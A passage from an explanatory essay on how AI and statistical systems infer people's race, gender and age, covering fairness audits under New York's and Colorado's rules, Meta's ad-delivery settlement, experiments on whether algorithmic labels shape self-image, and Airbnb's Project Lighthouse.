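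The audit can also understate discrimination. Suppose a third lender approves every member of A and no member of B, wherever they live. The auditor finds approval rates of 70 per cent in the rich neighbourhood and 30 per cent in the poor one, and reports a gap of 40 points when the true gap between A and B is 100.

An auditor can instead keep the probabilities, as a user of BISG can, and count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The results for the three lenders are:

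| Lender | True gap (points) | Gap using most likely label | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves by neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Slightly favours B among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approves only A | 100 | 40 | 16 |

Chen and colleagues prove that probabilities give the right answer, in a large enough sample, when a person's group makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address or other clue. The method is exactly right for the first lender, who treats neighbours alike, but it hides most of the third lender's discrimination because that lender doesn't meet the condition. The method is reliable only if a lender treats similar people from different groups the same, and that is usually what an auditor is trying to find out.

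They then tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Applicants had reported their own race, so the true gaps in approval rates were known. When race was guessed from the neighbourhood, using the most likely label overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using probabilities understated them. The most likely label was Black or Hispanic mainly in neighbourhoods where those groups were a majority, and lenders approved a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants there than elsewhere.

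The program overstated the gaps by more when it required a probability of 90 per cent before labelling anyone than when it required 50 per cent. The higher threshold also left 63 per cent of applicants unlabelled, compared with 6.5 per cent at the lower one. These choices can be expensive, since American regulators had used BISG to support a $98 million penalty against a car lender. An auditor with only inferred labels can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

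### Correcting a ranking with guessed labels

An employer who finds a gap may want to correct it, and some methods for doing so need a label for every individual. Ghosh and colleagues tested one that engineers at LinkedIn had built for recruiters' searches. It reorders a list so that each group's share of the top results is about the same as its share of the whole list. If women are 30 per cent of the candidates, at least three of the first ten and six of the first twenty must be women.

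The researchers ran the method on their lists of chess players, company founders and show jumpers, first with the recorded gender and perceived race and then with labels that programs had inferred from names or faces. The method made the lists much more proportional when it used the recorded labels. With inferred labels, the chess rankings were far less fair, and one was less fair than the original list. In that case a program had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic. They took places that the method had reserved for Hispanic men, who ended up less represented near the top than before the correction.

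Among the founders, a program failed to recognise three high-ranking Black men as Black. The method promoted two low-ranking Black men to correct the apparent shortage, which left Black men over-represented. The show-jumping lists became fairer overall, but Hispanic men, who were not disadvantaged in the original list, were disadvantaged afterwards.

Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels for this purpose unless they are extremely accurate. Their classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But a small group is still vulnerable to a good classifier's errors, because the few people it mislabels from a large group can outnumber the small group's members near the top of a list.

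### New York, Colorado and Meta

The three best-known American schemes for this kind of testing disagree about whether an auditor may guess people's demographic groups. In New York, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a Q&A for employers, states that they cannot use "imputed or inferred data" for a bias audit. Gibson Dunn's *NYC’s Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the federal EEO-1 form is looser, since an employer may record a worker's race from their appearance. Under New York's rules, an employer with too little data of its own can rely on other employers' records or on test data, for which DCWP has set no standards.

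The ban keeps the errors that Chen and colleagues describe out of the ratios, but it also excludes everyone who did not answer. This trade seems reasonable when most applicants answer, but not when few do.

Local Law 144 requires an audit, its publication and a notice to applicants, but it doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. Other laws cover discrimination, and Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* warns that publishing a low ratio could expose the employer to a lawsuit.

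Few employers have published audit results. Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Nobody can say how many of the rest were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Companies largely decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it has ignored the law.

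In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one that seemed not to comply, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The law remains in force, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

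A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. Insurers generally don't ask applicants their race, so the state's Division of Insurance proposed in September 2023 that life insurers estimate it with a version of BISG that also uses first names. They would then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, allowing for differences such as age, sex and tobacco use. Insurers that found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5 per cent in premiums, would have to run further tests to find which data caused it.

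In 2025 the division extended its general rules on managing algorithms from life insurance to car and health insurance, but the testing rule was still a draft at the end of that year. If it takes effect as drafted, insurers' tests will include nearly every applicant, even those who would have left a question about race blank. The tests will also include mislabelling errors that New York avoids. These errors can shrink the measured gap between groups, so a gap measured at just under five points could actually be larger.

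In *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, the British government takes a position between the two, accepting inference for detecting bias only in certain circumstances, for example when inferred characteristics would reveal bias better than the true ones. This could be the case when a landlord turns people away because their names sound foreign, whatever their actual ethnicity.

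Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further and used group estimates to change what its software did. The US Justice Department had accused the company of delivering housing advertisements in a discriminatory way, and in a June 2022 settlement Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees it. The new system compares the eligible audience with the people who see the advertisement, by sex and by race, which it estimates with BISG. It then adjusts the software's bids for advertising space to make the two groups more similar in makeup. The system works with totals, and Meta adds random noise to them to make any one person's estimated race harder to learn.

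The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the eligible and actual audiences differ by no more than 10 per cent by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements, and by estimated race for 81 per cent. Meta later extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, after which the settlement did not require Meta to keep the system running.

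These targets are measured using estimated race. BISG often misses Black people who live in mostly white suburbs, so an advertisement could reach the right number of people whom BISG classifies as Black while reaching too few Black suburbanites. Meta could meet its target exactly without either the company or the Justice Department noticing the shortfall.

### Federal policy since 2025

Federal policy has changed since the Justice Department reached that settlement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases and to remove disparate impact from their rules where they could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organisations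 that receive federal money. The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also began rewriting their rules to exclude it.

But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also applies to housing. In late 2026 a rejected applicant can still sue an employer over a low impact ratio, though a federal agency is unlikely to bring the case. States and cities can enforce their own laws. The applicant has trouble getting the figures, so published audits are more important than they were when federal investigators could demand the records.

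### Whether audits entrench official categories

Several researchers object that audits strengthen the categories they use. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who test algorithms treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, even though race is a product of history and institutions and governments have often measured it in order to dominate people.

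Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the program treated Black and white defendants differently. ProPublica's data came from a Florida sheriff's office, which sorted defendants into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other, almost the same list as the census. One of its reporters later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race. Police may record a person's race from what the person said, what an officer thought or what another file contained, and the same person's race can differ between files. Hundreds of papers have since discussed the case.

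Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, add that collecting demographic labels to test fairness can expand surveillance, misrepresent what it means to belong to a group, and let the organisation that runs the system define what counts as unfair.

These criticisms contain two claims that need different evidence. The first, that audits carry official categories into new places, is correct. New York took its list from a federal form, and any employer that wants to comply has a reason to put the same list on its application page. Colorado's draft and Meta's system rely on BISG, whose groups come from the census. The second claim, that this makes people hold the identities more firmly, is harder to support. Both papers argue from the history of state classification, and neither compares how people described themselves before and after an audit.

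Defenders of audits reply, much as Pritam Singh does in defence of India's caste tables, that nobody can show or remedy discrimination they have not measured. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when American health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but local and state records often left it out. The gaps concealed how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved. They write that without such data, a company typically releases a system and makes a hurried repair after someone exposes a flagrant failure, while less obvious discrimination stays hidden. Some companies prefer not to collect the data because knowing about a disparity could make them liable for it.

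The two sides disagree less than the word "entrench" suggests. Hanna and colleagues accept that measuring race is important for finding whom a system harms. They even reject a proposal to replace racial categories with groups that a program would derive from data on segregation, because race has real effects and people would read the new groups as races anyway. The need to detect discrimination is a strong reason to measure groups but a much weaker reason to use any particular list of them, since an audit that has only the category "Asian" cannot show that a tool rejects Vietnamese applicants in particular.

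### Who sees the results

New York's law gives job applicants more information than the other schemes do. Applicants normally state their own sex and race, so they know how the audit will count them. The employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software, and which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess, at least ten business days beforehand. It can do this with a general notice on its careers page. It must also post the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for every category, and keep them up for at least six months after it last uses the software. An applicant can learn from these figures that Black women had a ratio of 0.88, but not how the software scored her.

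Under Colorado's draft, insurers would report their results to the state regulator. Applicants would not learn which race an insurer had estimated for them, so they could not correct a mistake. Meta's results went to the Justice Department and an outside reviewer. A Facebook user who sees an advertisement for a flat cannot tell that an estimate of their race affected its delivery.

Governments also keep audits private. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and its 11-page analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained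 it through a freedom of information request.

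## Do AI labels change the people they describe?

People normally don't see the labels that software gives them, so researchers have to tell them about a label to study how they react to it. The best-known experiments did this with advertisements.

### Advertisements that imply something about the viewer

People who have just given to charity are more likely to give again if someone calls them charitable. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) tested whether an advertisement could have a similar effect without describing anyone. People who know that a company chose an advertisement for them based on their online activity may conclude that the company sees them as a certain kind of person.

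Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the experiments. After ten minutes online, 188 students saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age, gender and similar characteristics, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say that the advertisement suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, and that they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant.

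In another experiment, people who believed that their browsing had prompted an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product felt "greener" and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. This change in how they saw themselves could explain the donations, whereas being persuaded to buy the product would not.

Students who thought the restaurant had targeted them by age and gender were no more likely to want the coupon than students who were given no explanation. That makes sense, because a company that sends an advertisement to every woman of 20 has learned nothing about any one woman's tastes. But the experiment does not show that demographic labels have no effect on identity. The students already knew their age and gender, and the researchers tested whether they felt more sophisticated, not whether they felt younger or more female. A closer test would give people a demographic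 label they might be unsure about. For example, researchers could tell people with one Cherokee grandparent that software had classified them as Native American.

The label also had to be plausible. Advertisements for outdoor products did not affect people with no interest in the outdoors. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers call this good news for anyone who fears that advertisements could make them believe anything about themselves. The result suggests that a label mostly affects people who already lean towards it, such as someone who hikes occasionally and comes to feel outdoorsy.

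However, people sometimes make excuses for a wrong label. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) describes two interview studies in which people looked at what advertising systems had inferred about them. Many assumed that a surprising entry must reflect something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it.

Petro ran an experiment with unflattering advertisements, such as those for wrinkle cream or weight-loss programmes, and found some evidence that people temporarily saw themselves more negatively when they thought the advertisement was personalised. The result is tentative because the 120 participants were split into five groups of about 24. Petro had expected the advertisements to work by making people feel watched, but the data did not support this.

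People may simply resent an advertisement that singles them out by race. UCLA Anderson Review reports an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of an advertisement for plasters on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.24 among those told that it targeted only Black customers, with designs the company thought would appeal to them, and 6.99 among those told that it was for everyone. The difference is modest, and because participants rated the advertisement's fairness, it is weak evidence about how they saw themselves.

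### Recent evidence on AI profiles

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 test whether a label from an AI system changes how people see themselves, and none seem to use labels for race, gender, age group or caste. The closest recent work concerns personality and behaviour.

Shang, Cutrell, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a language model read 90 days of work messages and meeting transcripts from each of 20 employees of one organisation. The model rated each person on 23 traits, such as talkativeness and humour. The employees had already rated themselves, and they now compared the two sets of ratings, with quotations from their own conversations as evidence. The researchers recorded 411 of these comparisons:

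| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The employee agreed with the model | 141 |
| The employee rejected the model's rating | 142 |
| The employee settled on a middle position | 42 |
| The employee adopted the model's rating | 31 |
| No clear decision | 55 |

Employees moved towards the model's assessment in 73 comparisons, about a third of those in which they clearly disagreed with it at first. One said this assessment of their personality at work was better than their own.

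The quotations may have changed the employees' opinions of themselves more than the ratings did. Someone who reads a transcript of a joke they made, and remembers people laughing, has good reason to think they are funnier than they thought. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a second group who saw only the quotations. Flattery may also have contributed, because the model tended to rate people higher than they rated themselves on desirable traits such as precision. Each session lasted two hours, and nobody checked whether the employees still held their new opinions a month later.

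In other recent studies, people differed in how readily they accepted an AI system's picture of them. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a program reworded people's own thoughts more positively. Some participants felt that it was "twisting my words", and many treated the new version as outside advice rather than their own thinking. Teenagers seem readier to recognise themselves. The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds* reports interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds who thought their personalised feeds reflected them reliably. The interviews cannot show whether the feeds had also shaped how the teenagers saw themselves.

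### When software gets a person's gender wrong

Research on gender recognition deals with a demographic label, but it has mostly measured errors and feelings. X, formerly Twitter, infers a gender for users who have not given one. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,523 users in November 2023 and asked them to look up the gender on their account. Among those who had never stated a gender, 13 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men said the inferred one was wrong. The figure was 6 per cent for cisgender users, defined in the survey as those with a conventional gender expression, and 40 per cent for everyone else, a group of only 86 people. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *Gendering algorithms in social media*, found errors for nearly 20 per cent of 109 users.

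Many respondents were surprised that X had assigned them a gender. Users had to go through several menus and enter a password to find the label on the website, and the researchers could not find it in the mobile app. One respondent whom X had labelled male posted mainly about research and politics, and wondered whether the company considered those male activities.

People with a wrong label disliked automatic gender labelling more than people with a correct one. Their odds of giving a more favourable answer were 37 per cent lower on whether Twitter should assume a user's gender, and 68 per cent lower on being unable to remove the assumed gender. The mistake may not have caused all of this hostility, because the analysis controlled for sex and sexual orientation but not for gender expression, the best predictor of a wrong label. Non-binary users may well have objected to automatic gender labels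 before they saw their own.

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, note that a woman can correct a man who calls her "sir", but usually cannot correct a camera that labels her male. They propose that gender recognition programs let users change the result. This would help a transgender man whom a program labels as a woman. In a 2019 test they cite, four commercial programs labelled 98.3 per cent of women correctly, but only 70.5 per cent of transgender men. Letting users change the result would do less for people who reject every category on the list.

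*Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) cites an earlier study in which people found it worse to be misgendered by software than by a person, and suggests that this is because computers seem objective and final. If so, a machine's label might also influence people who are unsure of their gender more than a person's label would. None of these studies tested that. They show that people who are sure of their gender resent a wrong label, which is not a change of identity.

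### Changing the signals

Many people respond to an algorithm as some Punjabis responded to the land law, by changing what they present to it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player they had built. They told some people that the program learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened to each song. The first group pressed the two buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so the difference came from what people believed about the program.

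In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did something similar in everyday life. Some browsed in private mode, kept separate accounts for different moods or ignored songs they liked so they would not get too many similar ones. One reason was to avoid being "pigeonholed".

Such behaviour could make groups look more distinct in the data than they are. Suppose a jazz fan also enjoys pop songs but skips them for fear that the service will stop recommending jazz. The service's records will understate the fan's interest in pop. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which users exaggerate their differences from others, with particular consequences for minorities. A researcher who saw only the records could mistake this exaggeration for hardening.

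People also describe themselves differently when they expect a machine to judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found in twelve studies with 13,342 participants that people presented themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor than to a human one, because they believed that AI values analysis over intuition. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task on a seven-point scale. Those facing an AI assessor averaged 6.00, compared with 5.59 for those facing a person.

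Another of the studies helps distinguish a change in how people present themselves from a change in how they see themselves. More than 1,100 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some switched between a human and an AI assessor. Those who switched from a human to an AI became more analytical in their answers, and those who switched the other way became less so. If the first assessment had changed how people saw themselves, the effect should not have reversed so easily.

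Goergen and colleagues note that laws such as New York's Local Law 144 make more applicants aware that software is assessing them. This notice lets applicants prepare, so it may also change the answers they give.

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn presented themselves as men to try to change how its feed treated them. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, reports that Lucy Ferguson became "Luke" for 24 hours and her posts' impressions rose by 818 per cent compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported a rise of 220 per cent in the number of people she reached. eNCA's *Women don fake moustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* describes an investor who changed her pronouns and reported a rise of 244 per cent. But when Cass Cooper tried it, her visibility fell, which she attributed to LinkedIn now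 registering her as a Black man.

LinkedIn says its feed does not use gender, race or age to decide who sees a post. The women's results cannot refute this, because each woman compared different posts at different times, and people with dramatic results had more reason to publicise them. A better test would be to post the same text on the same day from many matched accounts.

Even if LinkedIn is right, its readers may prefer posts by men, and their clicks would then train the feed. An expert in The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* also expects the system to be sensitive to gendered language, since the language of business is "very male". A woman who adopted that style could reach more readers even if no program had labelled her female.

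There is much less evidence on how people respond to age prediction. A teenager who wants the adult version of ChatGPT might avoid writing about homework or use the chatbot at different hours, but no published experiment seems to have measured whether teenagers do this. There is also no evidence that being classified as a minor by a chatbot makes anyone feel younger.

### Labels that spread through records

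A label can spread from one computer system to another without any response from the person it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve explain that companies commonly use inference to fill gaps in their demographic records. Inference is cheap, and in many fields the law bars companies from asking for a person's race but not from estimating it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that platforms such as X can also add inferred gender to the data they later use to predict other things about their users.

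Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 belong to group B. A program labels everyone outside the group correctly but identifies only 600 of its members, and the company saves these labels in its records. A second developer then trains a new program on them. If the new program reproduces the labels perfectly, the developer will report an accuracy of 100 per cent, although the program misses 400 members of B. If it reproduces only 60 per cent of the B labels, it will find 360 members. The group's recorded share of customers will then be 3.6 per cent, although its actual share is still 10 per cent.

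This could happen wherever one model is trained on another's guesses, as Dasanaike's small name classifier was trained on Gemini's. Similarly, if a study infers the ethnicity of a country's voters from their names, later writers may cite its totals as facts about the population. Gemini's estimate of the Indigenous share of Costa Rica's electoral roll is easy to doubt because the census figure is much higher. In a country with no census figure, a model's estimate might be the only number available.

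Like the recoding in the 2020 American census, copying a label creates feedback only when somebody acts on the result. For example, a company might cut a service for group B because few customers seem to need it. Members of B may then go elsewhere, and the next count will find fewer of them.

The people who act on a record may also have aims that its makers never had. In *Who Do They Think You Are?*, Rahman describes the Dutch population register, which officials built for administration and statistics before the German occupation. It recorded who was Jewish, and its labels were mostly accurate, which made them so dangerous. The register later became the basis for special registration systems that played an important part in the arrest of Jews and Roma. In 1943 the Dutch resistance bombed the registry office in Amsterdam and destroyed about 15 per cent of its records.

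### The caste census and AI labels compared

The five conditions for a full feedback loop show where AI labels resemble the caste census and where they differ.

| Condition | Caste census | Targeted advertising | Age gating | Bias audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label reaches the person, or people and systems that deal with them | Enumerators asked for it, and officials used the totals | Software acts on it, but the person rarely sees it | ChatGPT acts on it, and OpenAI emails adults it moves | New York applicants usually state it themselves; people whose race an auditor infers seldom see the result |
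| Something depends on it | Honour, and later land, seats and jobs | Which offers a person sees | Which version of ChatGPT a person gets | Usually nothing at once for the individual, though the owner may change the tool |
| People can adopt it, contest it or organise around it | They petitioned, took new names and formed associations | Some change their settings or behaviour | Adults can prove their age, one at a time | People can choose an answer on a form but cannot correct a label they do not see |
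| It stays the same for long enough | Ten years between counts, though officials often regrouped castes | It can change after a few clicks | It lasts until a new estimate or proof of age | The categories last for years, but an inferred label can change with the method |
| Someone repeats the measurement | Every ten years, until 1931 for most castes | Continuously | Repeatedly, until the user proves they are an adult | Every year in New York |

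AI systems meet the last condition better than the census did, since they can measure people every day, but they do worst on the third. In 1901, the Khatris could protest because they had learned which varna officials planned to assign them, and they already knew who the other Khatris were. A person to whom BISG assigns a 67 per cent probability of being Black does not know the figure, and neither do the others who share it. An advertising profile may also change before anyone has time to object. A patent that Yahoo! filed in 2006 describes scores based on how recent, frequent and intense a user's clicks were, so a week of different browsing could produce a different label.

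A label is easier to fight when people can see it. In November 2018, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh went on strike over new identity cards. According to Rahman, the cards described them as "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar National", and the refugees demanded that the cards include the word "Rohingya". They could organise because each of them had been offered the same card and could read it.

People can sometimes organise without seeing a label. The women on LinkedIn started a campaign when they only suspected that the system treated women differently. But they already thought of themselves as women. It would be much harder to organise people around an advertising category that a program had recently invented and that they had never heard of. Demographic inference is therefore more likely to affect groups that people already recognise than to create new ones.

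### Whether a hidden label can cause feedback

A convincing objection to the claim that hidden AI labels directly change identities is that people cannot identify with a category they have never heard of. Rahman quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that ideas about people who fit a label "shape the ways people conceive of themselves and their projects", which requires people to know both the ideas and the label. None of the experiments above contradicts this objection, because in all of them people knew, or believed they knew, how a system had judged them.

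Feedback can also arise from how others treat a person. Suppose a job site infers gender from browsing and labels 1,000 users as men and 1,000 as women. A tenth of each group would apply for an engineering job if they saw it advertised. The site has 1,000 advertisements to show, one per person, and initially shows 800 to men and 200 to women.

| Inferred label | Users | Saw the advertisement | Applied | Applications per user | Applications per advertisement shown |
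|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 8% | 10% |
| Women | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 2% | 10% |

If the site estimates interest from applications per user, it will rate men as four times as likely to want engineering jobs. If it then divides the next 1,000 advertisements in proportion to past applications, it will again show 800 to men and 200 to women and receive 80 applications from men and 20 from women. Its forecast will look accurate every time, and this can happen without any user knowing about the label. If the site had started by showing 500 advertisements to each group, the same rule would have kept the split equal.

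A developer who compared applications per advertisement shown would find no difference between the groups and could correct the mistake. Correcting it would become harder if the treatment went on for years. Some of the men would have become engineers and would be more interested in engineering jobs, while women who started with the same interest would have found other careers, so the difference between the groups would now be real. The site would have made men and women less alike without changing how anybody described their gender, much as police registration could raise the Kallars' recorded crime.

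Age prediction could also change people's behavior in ways that seem to confirm the prediction. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen version of ChatGPT does not imply that it has feelings. Suppose that OpenAI moves an adult to this version by mistake, and she doesn't prove her age. She uses the study tools and takes her more personal questions to another chatbot. Her conversations now look more like a teenager's, so if OpenAI estimates her age again from the topics she discusses, the mistake may seem correct. She could fix this with an identity document, but a person whose inferred race or caste affects what they see has no such document and may not know that there is anything to correct.

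## Ways to measure groups with less effect on them

An organisation that measures groups can try to break the feedback loop by changing which answers it accepts, who assigns the label, where the label is kept or how it chooses the groups. It can also decide not to measure. Researchers have identified some of the drawbacks of these changes, but nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether they reduce the effect on people's identities.

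### What people may answer

A form can let people write their own answer, tick several boxes or decline to answer. These options matter most to people whom a fixed list would push into a group. If a form with the categories A and B also accepted "both" and "neither", and its owner published those answers unchanged, many of these people would not be given a new label to adopt.

Totals are difficult to calculate when people can tick more than one group or decline to answer. Suppose that of 100 people, 60 tick only A, 25 tick only B, 10 tick both and 5 decline.

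| Counting rule | A | B | B's share of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only people who ticked one box | 60 | 25 | 29% |
| Count everyone who ticked the box | 70 | 35 | 33% |
| Split people who ticked both | 65 | 30 | 32% |
| Count people who ticked both as B | 60 | 35 | 37% |

A doctor looking for everyone who might carry a disease common in group B would want to count all 35. A government dividing seats in proportion to population would not want to count ten people twice. People could give a mixed answer, but an official still decides how to count it.

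Open-text questions, such as India's caste question, give even more discretion to the officials who code the answers. A census office can limit this discretion by storing each original answer with its code and publishing the coding rule, so that others can recount the answers under a different rule. However, storing the original answers creates a privacy risk, because a rare caste name in a small village may identify a family.

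Letting people decline protects those who object to the question, but it makes the results less certain. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants who say they belong to group B, and 10 of the 50 who decline to answer. If the 40 it rejected from those 50 all belonged to B and the 10 it selected did not, its selection rate for B would be 29 per cent. If only the 10 it selected belonged to B, the rate would be 45 per cent. An auditor could publish this range instead of leaving the 50 out.

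Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* warns against categories that cannot vary between places or over time. More flexible answer options should help categories vary, but there is little evidence on whether they also keep people's identities from becoming more fixed. The United States has let people select more than one race since its 2000 census, but it changed the form nationwide, so no region kept the old one for comparison.

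### Self-identified and perceived race

Self-identification gives people the most control over their label, and Andrus and Villeneuve think it is probably the most accurate method. It also leaves the most gaps in the data, because many people will not share sensitive information unless they gain something or support the purpose. An observer can label everyone, but only with the identity the observer perceives.

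Perceived identity can be a better label than self-identification for detecting discrimination. Suppose that 100 people who identify as Black each ask to rent a room. Hosts perceive 80 of them as Black and accept 64 (80 per cent). They perceive the other 20 as white and accept 19 (95 per cent), the same rate as for white guests. An audit based on self-identification would show that hosts accept 83 per cent of Black guests, 12 points below the white rate. An audit based on perceived race would show a gap of 15 points, which is the difference made by the hosts' perceptions. Self-identification would be the right label for measuring how easily Black people find somewhere to stay, because all 100 should then count.

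In 2020 the rental company Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, which uses perceived race to measure discrimination on its platform in the United States. Black travellers, many using the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, had described being turned away by hosts. Airbnb developed the project with Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation. The company tells users that discrimination depends on perception, "regardless of whether that perception is accurate", and lets them opt out.

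Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe how the company gets from a guest's photograph to a total for a group:

1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs these counts until at least five guests share each combination, and drops guests whose counts are too unusual. For example, a guest with one acceptance and one rejection and another with one acceptance and two rejections could both become guests with one acceptance and 1.5 rejections.
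3. It gives each guest a random number and sends the number, first name and photograph to an outside partner, in an encrypted file that only the partner can open. Airbnb does not keep the list that links the numbers to accounts.
4. People working for the partner record the race they perceive from each name and photograph. They send back only the races and the random numbers.
5. Airbnb uses the numbers to join the races to the blurred counts, then deletes the numbers. If all the guests who share a combination of counts also have the same perceived race, it first changes one of their labels at random.
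6. It calculates an acceptance rate for each group, and the system deletes the data after 30 days.

Without the random change in step 5, an employee could learn a guest's perceived race without knowing which row was hers. An employee who knew her booking history could work out which five or more rows might be hers, and those rows might all have the label "white".

Airbnb uses human labellers partly because its early tests found BISG too inaccurate for this purpose. It also wanted more advice from civil rights and privacy groups before using software that infers race from faces. The labellers always see a guest's photograph, but since 2018 hosts have seen it only after accepting the booking. The labellers will therefore label as Black some guests whose race the host could not have guessed, so the results may understate how differently hosts treat guests they believe to be Black.

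### What the blurring costs

Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with between 150,000 and 600,000 booking requests to measure how much the blurring would reduce accuracy. In one set, which used 400,000 requests, a change to the website reduced the acceptance gap by one percentage point. The average estimate of this reduction was 3.4 per cent too small when at least five guests shared each combination of counts, and 11.3 per cent too small when at least 100 did. Across the simulations, the blurring raised the smallest change that an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20 per cent, which Airbnb can make up for by running experiments longer.

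A smaller organisation may not have that option. Even Airbnb would find it harder to compare regions, because fewer guests within each region share the same counts, so the company would have to blur the counts more. The groups on which an audit already has the least information would lose the most detail.

Some risk to privacy also remains. Basu and colleagues thought the most likely attack was someone at the outside partner matching the photographs with pictures on the internet. They considered it less likely that a member of Airbnb's team would alter the program to keep the link between accounts and random numbers, but that change would expose the perceived race of everyone in the data.

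Airbnb published its first results in December 2022, from a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021. Guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent for guests perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that by 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8 and 96.2 per cent, so the gap had narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

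The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. Black guests' requests failed 8.6 per cent of the time in 2021 and 5.2 per cent in 2023, while white guests' requests failed 5.9 and 3.8 per cent of the time. A Black guest's request was 46 per cent more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021, and still 37 per cent more likely in 2023. The gap narrowed mostly because failures became rarer for everyone. Airbnb also attributes much of the narrowing to general changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval. Hiding photographs until after the booking, a measure aimed directly at bias, had earlier closed only about a fifth of the gap.

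Lighthouse keeps the loop from starting because guests and hosts never learn which label the partner assigned, so guests cannot adopt it and hosts cannot act on it. However, the published totals are still broken down by race, and campaigners can use them much as caste leaders used census tables. The method also cannot help a guest prove that a particular host rejected her because of her race.

Airbnb decides what Lighthouse measures. People who worked on Lighthouse's first phase told Tech Brew (2021) that it concentrated on acceptance rates, a focus that probably left out questions such as the effect of Airbnb's pricing software. Airbnb has since banned caste discrimination, but Lighthouse has no caste categories, and a first name and photograph would often be poor evidence of caste.

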